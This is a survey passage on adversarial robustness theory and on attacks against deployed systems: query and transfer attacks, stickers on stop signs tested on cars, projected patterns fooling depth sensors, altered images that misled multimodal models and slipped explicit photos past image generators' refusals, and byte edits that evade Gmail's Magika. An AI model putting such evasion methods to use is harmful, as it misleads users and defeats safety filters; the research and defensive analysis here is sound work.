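A robust classifier may exist and still have to be less accurate on unaltered inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an artificial task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
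- Each weak feature is a normal variable with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 3,072 weak features and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label. But the average of all d has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

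Under the theorem, any classifier for this task with accuracy 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For 99% accuracy and p = 95%, the limit is 19%.

This happens because of inputs whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. Without an attack, they are rare and their correct label is −1, because the strong feature happens to be misleading. With an attack, they are common and their correct label is usually +1, because the attacker has changed the weak features. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, so it can't be right in both. To reach 99% accuracy without an attack, it has to follow the weak features on these inputs, which makes it usually wrong on them under attack.

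The proof assumes that classes overlap once the attacker has made a change, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found a gap between image classes. If the classes are separate at the chosen budget, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. Defended CIFAR-10 networks are still about 8 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary ones, but the cause may be limited data or imperfect training rather than an inherent conflict.

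### Training on non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether real images contain anything like the weak features. They call a feature non-robust if it helps to predict the label but a small change can reverse it. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take an ordinary trained network and a training image, such as a photograph of a dog.
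2. Choose another label, such as "cat", and alter the image slightly until the network outputs it.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing useful from them. The table gives the second network's accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

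| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, every class relabelled as the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog photograph has the label of the next class, so a network that learned from the visible content would mislabel ordinary photographs of dogs. The new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the small changes must have carried real information about the classes. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same non-robust features.

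In a companion experiment, the team built images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

Critics accepted the measurements but questioned how much they explain. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others. Networks trained on these examples did not learn to classify ordinary images, so some adversarial examples seem to be quirks of one network. Goh (2019) found that some information about robust features had leaked into the randomly relabelled images. A linear classifier restricted to such features and trained on these images reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. It did worse than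 guessing when trained on the data with shifted labels, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) adds that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels, for example to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. These features may therefore be shortcuts that suit supervised classification rather than general properties of the images. The experiment remains strong evidence that many adversarial changes use real regularities in the data, but it doesn't prove that an accurate classifier has to use them.

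### The number of training examples

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, finding it may take more data than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian classes with opposite means. In this setting, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed for robustness to L-infinity changes of a fixed size grows roughly as √d, where d is the input dimension.

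A calculation with d = 3,072 shows why. Let every entry of one class's mean be either +1 or −1, let the other class's mean be its negative, and add noise with a standard deviation of 4 to every value. A linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights is more than 99.9% accurate, because the contributions from the means add up over the 3,072 products of weight and input while the noise mostly cancels.

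An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise, which cancels on clean inputs, but the attacker can exploit each noisy weight separately. The weights have an average size of about 3.3, so the attack subtracts about 5,050 from a typical score of 3,072, and accuracy falls to about 2%. Averaging 16 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 4 to 1 and the average size of the weights to about 1.2. The attack then subtracts only about 1,790, and accuracy under attack is again above 99.9%.

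The √d rate holds for the Gaussian problem but need not apply to photographs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also show that robust learning requires only a limited amount of data in many settings. Suppose a list of N classifiers contains a robust one for every distribution the learner might face. The learner can rule out the bad classifiers by testing each one's worst-case error on the training examples, and the number of examples required grows only with log N. The Gaussian problem has about 2^d possible distributions, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. The same reasoning applies to data close to the output of a neural generator of limited size.

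The logarithm can still be enormous if the list has to be long enough. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2025) describe a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. They also found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. If that rate continued, another 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

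That measurement is more relevant to practice than the theorems, but it covers only one dataset and current training methods. Nobody knows how long the rate would hold. The measurement is consistent with the gains in certified accuracy that LipNeXt and BRONet got from using generated images.

### Learning with a majority vote

In learning theory, the number of examples that is enough for any distribution usually depends on the VC dimension d of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. (In this subsection, d no longer stands for the number of input values.) For ordinary learning, about d/e examples are enough if one chooses a classifier from the class and it fits them, where e is the acceptable error rate.

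Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class with VC dimension 1 and a set of allowed changes to the input for which no algorithm that outputs a member of the class can learn robustly. This includes an idealised form of adversarial training that finds the member with the lowest worst-case error on the training set. They also proved that robust learning is possible whenever the VC dimension is finite, if the algorithm can combine several members into a classifier outside the class. However, their upper bound on the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

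Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential dependence on d. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that a number of examples proportional to d is enough when some member of the class is perfectly robust. In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave an independent proof and also obtained the best possible rate when no member is perfectly robust. In the worst case over distributions, robust learning therefore needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make.

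Both use bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Suppose every classifier is wrong on 1% of the allowed versions of a new image, but different classifiers are wrong on different versions. None of them is robust at that image, but about 99% of them are right on any particular version, so the vote can be robust.

Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each of the m training examples with probability one half and train a perfectly robust classifier on the rest of the set that remains. The proof leaves out one example at a time and counts the examples, q in all, on which the vote of the others fails:

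1. For each such example, choose an allowed version that the vote gets wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong there, while every classifier trained with it is right.
2. It follows that at least a sixteenth of all the classifiers are wrong on q/5 or more of the chosen versions.
3. A class with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of different error patterns on q inputs, at most (2.72q/d)^d when q is larger than d.
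4. A pattern with q/5 errors can arise only if the random selection omitted all q/5 of those examples, which has a probability of at most 2^(−q/5).

For large q, these omissions are too unlikely to account for a sixteenth of the classifiers, and the calculation gives q ≤ 60d. The expected share of new inputs on which the vote is not robust is therefore at most about 60d/m, which is 1% for d = 10 and m = 60,000 examples.

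The result doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Their two Gaussian classes are so easy to tell apart that ordinary learning needs only one example, far fewer than a linear classifier needs in the worst case. On such an easy distribution, robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning without raising the worst-case requirement.

The guarantee does not apply in practice to deep networks. VC dimension grows at least about as fast as the number of weights, so even a network with 6 million weights needs more than about 360 million examples before the limit falls below 100%. The proof also assumes that each classifier is exactly robust on its training examples, which adversarial training only approximates. Montasser proved that, for some classes, any method that relies on such training runs needs almost 2^(d+1) of them, however much data it has, though many natural classes need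 far fewer. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes among adversarially trained networks reduce robust overfitting.

### Computational hardness

These theorems count each training run as a single step, however long it takes. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that computation can be the obstacle to robustness. They constructed a task that a simple linear classifier solves on unaltered inputs and for which a classifier robust to large changes exists. A modest number of examples contains enough information to find the robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm of a certain type can find one that is robust even to small changes.

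The hardness result applies to statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data, such as the average slope of a loss. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The construction hides two well-separated classes in a few random directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud. Along those directions, the averages of many simple quantities match those of an ordinary Gaussian, so each query gives almost no information about which directions matter. Even with extremely precise answers, the algorithm needs exponentially many queries.

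Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction to one type of algorithm by relying on a standard assumption from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can tell from a truly random string. The task has two classes:

- Class 0 consists of a 0 followed by the output of the generator.
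- Class 1 consists of a 1 followed by a truly random string.

A classifier can achieve perfect accuracy by reading the first bit, but an attacker can erase that information by changing that bit. A robust classifier then has to recognise the generator's output. A secret key makes this possible, so an efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it from examples would break the generator.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that this classifier is efficient only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits, because it tries every possible correction. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which let a program recover a message after some of its bits have changed. The new robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits and is still infeasible to learn. They also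 constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but all of them take too long to run.

Degwekar and colleagues proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, in their sense, then the task yields a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. With some further natural properties, it would also yield a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if image classification did that, so they suggest that robust image classifiers may be efficiently learnable by a method nobody has discovered. However, their definition of hardness requires a single efficient attacker to defeat every efficiently learned classifier, so image classification could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

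Less artificial tasks can be hard too. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) finds that robustly learning monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "features 3 and 7 are both present", becomes infeasible if the attacker is strong enough. It suggests that requiring a correct label everywhere within a ball around each input may be too strict.

Computational hardness can also limit the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power can't find them. This is weaker than a certificate, and nobody has shown that ordinary image classifiers have this protection.

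### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to the size of a network. Their theorem is about functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n training examples, each a list of d numbers with a typical length of about 1. It makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, so that no function of the input predicts them perfectly.
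- The parameters are not astronomically large, and the function changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of them, or they are a mixture of groups that do.

Any function that fits the training labels with error below the noise level must then have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how close the fit is. With d = 3,072 and as many parameters as examples, this lower bound is about 55. Lowering it to about 1 requires nd parameters, or 3,072 per example.

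The proof begins with a single function and random labels of +1 and −1. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry keeps most of its values close to their average, so it can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another. The probability that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably, again leaving out logarithms. It is likely that any of them fits only if p is at least nd/L², and rearranging this inequality gives the law.

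Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". MNIST has 60,000 training images, and its digits have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. With 15 to 150 effective dimensions, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. The networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, so the ranges overlap. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, many more than in any robust network of the time. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, is still below that range, so it doesn't test the estimate.

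The law gives a network size that is necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a simple kind of network, with random and fixed first-layer weights, that stays non-robust at any size. The law also doesn't apply when early stopping keeps a network from fitting the noise. Bartoldson and colleagues beat a much larger network with a smaller one trained on more images.

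Researchers have since tested which assumptions the law needs. Bubeck and Sellke left open an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size. Shmalo proved it, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLUs and all other piecewise-linear activation functions in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (July 2026). Shmalo used generative AI to draft and revise the paper faster.

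Networks with unlimited weights can't be counted by dividing up the possible weights, so Shmalo counted the functions instead. Each ReLU bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces can't cancel each other out. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can jump by at most 2L at any bend, however large the weights are. It is still unknown whether the law holds without the logarithm, or for smooth activation functions in general. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that the law is false for three-layer networks with unlimited weights.

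Peter proved versions for data with weaker concentration, for mixtures of groups that differ in how spread out they are, for networks with several outputs, and for examples that depend on one another in sequence. The proofs give explicit constants, which Peter did not try to optimise. For Gaussian inputs of length about 1, 50,000 examples and 50,000 parameters, the minimum Lipschitz constant they guarantee is at most about 0.06. A function that fits opposite labels on typical pairs of such inputs already needs a Lipschitz constant above 1. At the scale of CIFAR-10, the law therefore describes how the requirement grows but gives no usable minimum.

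The law is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, proves a bound that grows as n^(1/d) for any bounded data. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, that factor is 1.004.

Only the distance to the decision boundary matters for a classifier's robustness, so a small Lipschitz constant is also not strictly necessary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) proved a version for that distance. In a finite family of about eᵖ classifiers, with p at least n, a classifier that fits all n training examples has an average distance to its boundary of at most order p/(n√d). Classifiers with about as many parameters as examples therefore have boundaries close to typical inputs.

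A smooth fit to the training set also does not ensure robustness on new data. Bubeck and Sellke had named the connection between the two as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can conflict when labels are noisy. Suppose that the noise alone causes an average squared error of 1 on new data, while a smooth function has a training error of 0.25. If no allowed change to an input can move the function's output by more than 0.1, its worst-case training error is at most (0.5 + 0.1)², or 0.36. Its worst-case error on new data is still at least 1, which is at least 0.64 higher.

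## Tests and observations of deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who had a classifier's weights and could feed it image files directly. Someone who attacks a commercial product usually sees only its outputs. The product may also photograph a physical object, combine many images or pass its input through several filters. Researchers have tested far fewer products than laboratory models, and the results vary widely.

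### Transfer and query attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the target. This can work because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. The substitute may be a public model for a similar task or one the attacker trains on the target's answers.

In a query attack, the attacker submits many altered versions of an image to the target system and uses its answers to choose further changes. If the target returns scores, the attacker can raise one colour value slightly and measure how the scores change. Estimating a whole gradient this way takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and over 150,000 for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. Practical attacks therefore change many values at once or try random changes and keep those that help, as Square Attack does. If the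 target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets a wrong label and move it towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong label.

The target's operator can notice and block thousands of similar queries. An attacker can avoid this by crafting adversarial examples on a public substitute model, but can't know in advance whether they will transfer to the target.

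Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested commercial services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They used MetaMind's online service to train a digit classifier that returned only predicted labels. They then trained a substitute model on those labels, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built using the substitute. A model hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96.19%, and one hosted by Google mislabelled 88.94%. The researchers had these models trained on MNIST for the study, so the tests did not cover products in use.

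### A black-box attack with a proof

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that, under certain conditions, their transfer attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a small substitute on the target's labels for the original image and others close to it.
2. Use gradients to find an adversarial example for the substitute, and submit it to the target.
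3. If the target still gives the correct label, add the altered image and that label to the substitute's training set.
4. Repeat, but search only within a smaller distance of the last failed image.

The distance between successive images shrinks by a factor t each round, so after n rounds it is at most εtⁿ. Suppose the substitute has learned the correct label for the last failed image, that this label's score exceeds every other by more than 2h, and that no score can change by more than k per unit of distance. Once kεtⁿ is below h, the substitute must also label the next image correctly. But step 2 requires an image that the substitute gets wrong, so the search can't have continued that long and must have fooled the target earlier. With the paper's values of t = 0.99 and ε = 0.125, and with k = 10 and h = 0.1 for illustration, kεtⁿ falls below h after about 250 rounds.

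The proof assumes that step 2 succeeds in every round. If the target is robust throughout the budget, the substitute keeps learning correct labels until step 2 fails, and the theorem no longer applies. A failed search therefore does not prove that the target is robust.

The attack succeeded on every photograph in tests on two networks, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each, and used about 490 queries on average. When the target returned only labels, the average L-infinity change was 0.153 for one network and 0.165 for the other. Both exceed the stated budget of 0.125, so some successes lie outside the region the theorem covers. Several older attacks without a guarantee also succeeded on every photograph, but most needed larger changes.

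### Altered road signs

An attacker who alters a physical object doesn't control the camera's distance and angle or the lighting. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore searched for one pattern that lowers the average loss for a chosen wrong label over many views of a sign. They used real photographs as well as artificial changes in brightness and position. They confined the pattern to areas shaped like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

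Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. These were white-box attacks on classifiers the team had built, one of which was 91% accurate on ordinary signs. The classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign in the scene first.

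Researchers soon disagreed about whether such attacks also fool detectors, which both locate and classify objects. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues tried the altered signs on leading detectors and found that the attack failed. Eykholt and colleagues replied with a version designed for a detector. The failure of an attack built for a different kind of model is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack adapted to the model may still succeed. Fixed attacks are weak tests of new defences for the same reason.

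### Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and generated each one using two public detectors. Each car could recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs or both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour in afternoon sun.

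Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the rest never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other academic models. Both successful combinations targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. One used the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The attack with the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

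Three runs give little evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works 40% of the time would still fail all three about one time in five. But 84 failures in 84 runs make it unlikely that many of the 28 combinations work often. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate includes every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

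Part of the explanation may be a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. When they showed three of the cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the cars still acted on it when they reached the place where it had been. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign 35% of the time. Memory makes it easier for an attack to make a false sign appear, because one detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, a false sign would appear 65% of the time.

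However, memory of signs can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own software probably mattered too. The results also don't show that the cars would resist an attacker who had their software, since every attack in the study was a transfer attack.

### Striped patterns and estimates of depth

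Some patterns, such as regular stripes, mislead a vision system without being optimised to do so. A stereo system finds the same point in images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them. With cameras 20 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 200 divided by the shift in pixels, so a shift of 20 pixels means 10 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 25 pixels matches just as well and gives 8 metres, and a shift of 15 gives about 13.

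In September 2026, the University of Florida announced that simple visual patterns can fool several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement doesn't say how often the attack succeeded.

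Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. For conventional algorithms, her team's defence recognises repeated patterns and prevents the software from choosing the wrong match.

According to the announcement, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simple repetition inside a small patch had little effect. The system estimated 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away, and the attack needed a more structured pattern. The two results may differ because of the pattern's size, its placement or the system tested. In either case, the pattern changes many pixels by large amounts, so a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 would not cover it.

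### Multimodal models

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) tested six deployed systems that answer questions about images. The study used public image models to compute small changes to pictures, then submitted the altered pictures to the systems. In most tests, the L-infinity budget was 8/255. The aim was to make a system interpret a picture differently from a person and give an answer consistent with that misreading.

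One test used eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, and each model was asked five times whether the event was real. Another used 90 altered portraits of ten public figures, and the models were asked who was shown. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out of the second test because they decline to identify people.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the person | Named the person the attacker chose |
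|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines | declines |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines | declines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The ranking in the first column is based on only eight photographs, so small differences mean little. The second test shows that hiding an identity is much easier than substituting a chosen one.

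The errors also affected advice and moderation. With a larger budget of 32/255, five models each described an acne drug that causes birth defects as safe in pregnancy in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. Image generators that had refused all of a set of explicit photographs accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the alteration. All the models recommended a cheap watch over a much better one after the researchers altered its picture.

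The attacks had limits. Models read printed text well, so pictures with prominent text needed larger changes, and a question about the text could restore the right answer. Long answers sometimes named the object the model had wrongly perceived, which could alert the user. The changes were also slightly visible at high resolution. But an attacker can test pictures privately and publish only those that work, so the success rates may understate the risk.

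These transfer attacks did much better than those on cars. An uploaded file reaches the model with its pixel changes nearly intact, while a sticker has to survive printing, distance and changing light. The attacker also needs only one picture to work once, whereas hiding a sign from a car that keeps detected signs in memory requires fooling it throughout the approach.

### Malware and the limits of pixel budgets

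For photographs, a small budget for changes roughly ensures that a person still sees the same thing in the picture. Malware isn't judged by how it looks to a person. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that a file either does harm when it runs or it doesn't. If an attacker changes 1,000 bytes and the file still works, it is still malware. Similarly, an attacker can change any number of bytes in a web page's hidden comments without changing the displayed page.

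Changing a single byte can break a program. On common PC processors, the byte value 116 can stand for "jump if equal" and 117 for "jump if not equal", so raising a byte by one can reverse a decision in the code. A norm budget would allow this change but forbid many larger edits that do no harm. A better threat model specifies which edits keep the file working, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013 when they let the attacker add keywords to a PDF but not remove them.

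Nasr and colleagues tested Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. They measured the model's fragility by counting changed bytes. Magika reads up to 1,536 bytes of each file, and changing 13 of them made it misidentify the type in 90% of cases. Such an error could send a malicious document to a scanner built for another format. Google had published the model, and Gmail used the same weights, so this was a white-box attack on a production system.

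The 90% figure refers to Magika alone. With Google's permission, the team also showed, as a proof of concept, that some samples could get past the whole pipeline, but did not measure how often. They then developed a defence that relies on keeping some information secret, and Google deployed it. Against the new version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. A stronger attack might do better. The team aimed to make the network hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, which is a more modest goal than a guarantee.

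### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all these attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simpler methods, and that companies have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The team, which included people from industry, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients.

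Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company's deployed detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, they found evasion techniques known for decades.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" argues that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least effort, and that a neural network is often just one of several obstacles. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the early ones block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts. Few events reach the deep learning model in the last layer, and the system doesn't respond at once, so an attacker gets little feedback to guide a search for inputs that evade it. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed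 team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation algorithm.

Research papers rarely measure the cost of carrying out an attack. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

Other evidence points the same way:

- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model or query it freely.
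- *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. They gave evasion an average rating of 1.99 and poisoning, which corrupts the training data, 2.37. The answers varied widely, and the difference was barely significant.
- *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed over 250 practitioners and concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they usually do, although the standard attacks do apply to some systems.

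Surveys measure what practitioners believe and have noticed, which may differ from what attackers do. Incident evidence is also incomplete, because a successful adversarial example leaves a wrong answer and often no sign of why. The phishing sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page the detector confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

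Some recorded cases are closer to the research. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one case, people trained a substitute for the email filter of the security company Proofpoint and used it to find messages that the filter would miss. In another, a leak at the face-recognition company Clearview AI exposed information that could have helped an attacker. The review also describes a real evasion closer to brute force. The catalogue includes both incidents and exercises by researchers, so the number of entries doesn't show how often criminals use these methods.

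Nasr and colleagues answer the economic argument with the example of Gmail. Writing malware that hides its behaviour from an advanced scanner takes skill and labour, while misdirecting the file took a few changed bytes and a standard algorithm. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* argues that image changes users can't see, which had little value against a lone classifier, are valuable to attackers when people trust a model's account of a picture. Both papers show that a gradient attack can now be the easier option, though neither reports that criminals have used one.

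This dispute matters more for choosing which defences to buy than for testing a claim of robustness. A company with a limited budget may reasonably deal with the easiest attacks first, and a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers can be useful. But if its designers claim that no allowed change alters the prediction, one successful gradient attack disproves the claim, even if no criminal would have tried it.

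### Whether certificates make a system secure

*Position*, by Cullen, Montague and colleagues, argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A deployed system receives inputs without their true labels or any indication of whether someone has altered them. A certificate doesn't supply this information, because attacked inputs can also be certified, as the spoofing attacks on smoothed classifiers showed. The paper calls this detection without distinction. It also warns that an attacker can leave the region a certificate covers by choosing a different norm or rotating the image.

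Cullen and colleagues are more concerned about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certified may neglect other protections, which the paper calls security theatre. They also say that buyers have difficulty choosing between methods, because researchers seldom compare the methods' memory and computing needs on equal terms. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, testing on data from real applications, and developing audited open-source code.

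The technical objection is correct, but certificates can still rule out one cause of a wrong answer. If an input has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker can't have moved it by more than 0.5, the model must give the original input the same label, so any attack didn't change the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the certified norm and size, but real attackers don't have to stay within them.

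The paper also considers the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answers that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how companies would behave, based on an analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies have sometimes used as advertising. It is not based on observations of certified systems in use, which are still rare.

Rando and colleagues give a different reason to study precise problems. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem, necessary for security but not sufficient. It is useful because researchers can measure progress on it. With language models, by contrast, the attacker may write anything, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. They argue that if the field can't solve the precise problem, it has little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

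In its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identifies three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or take a lot of computation. NIST also calls the design of mitigations ad hoc and fallible for now, because many tasks have no learning algorithm with proven security. An organisation that deploys a model without proven security therefore has to limit the damage from wrong predictions by other means, such as further filters or human review.
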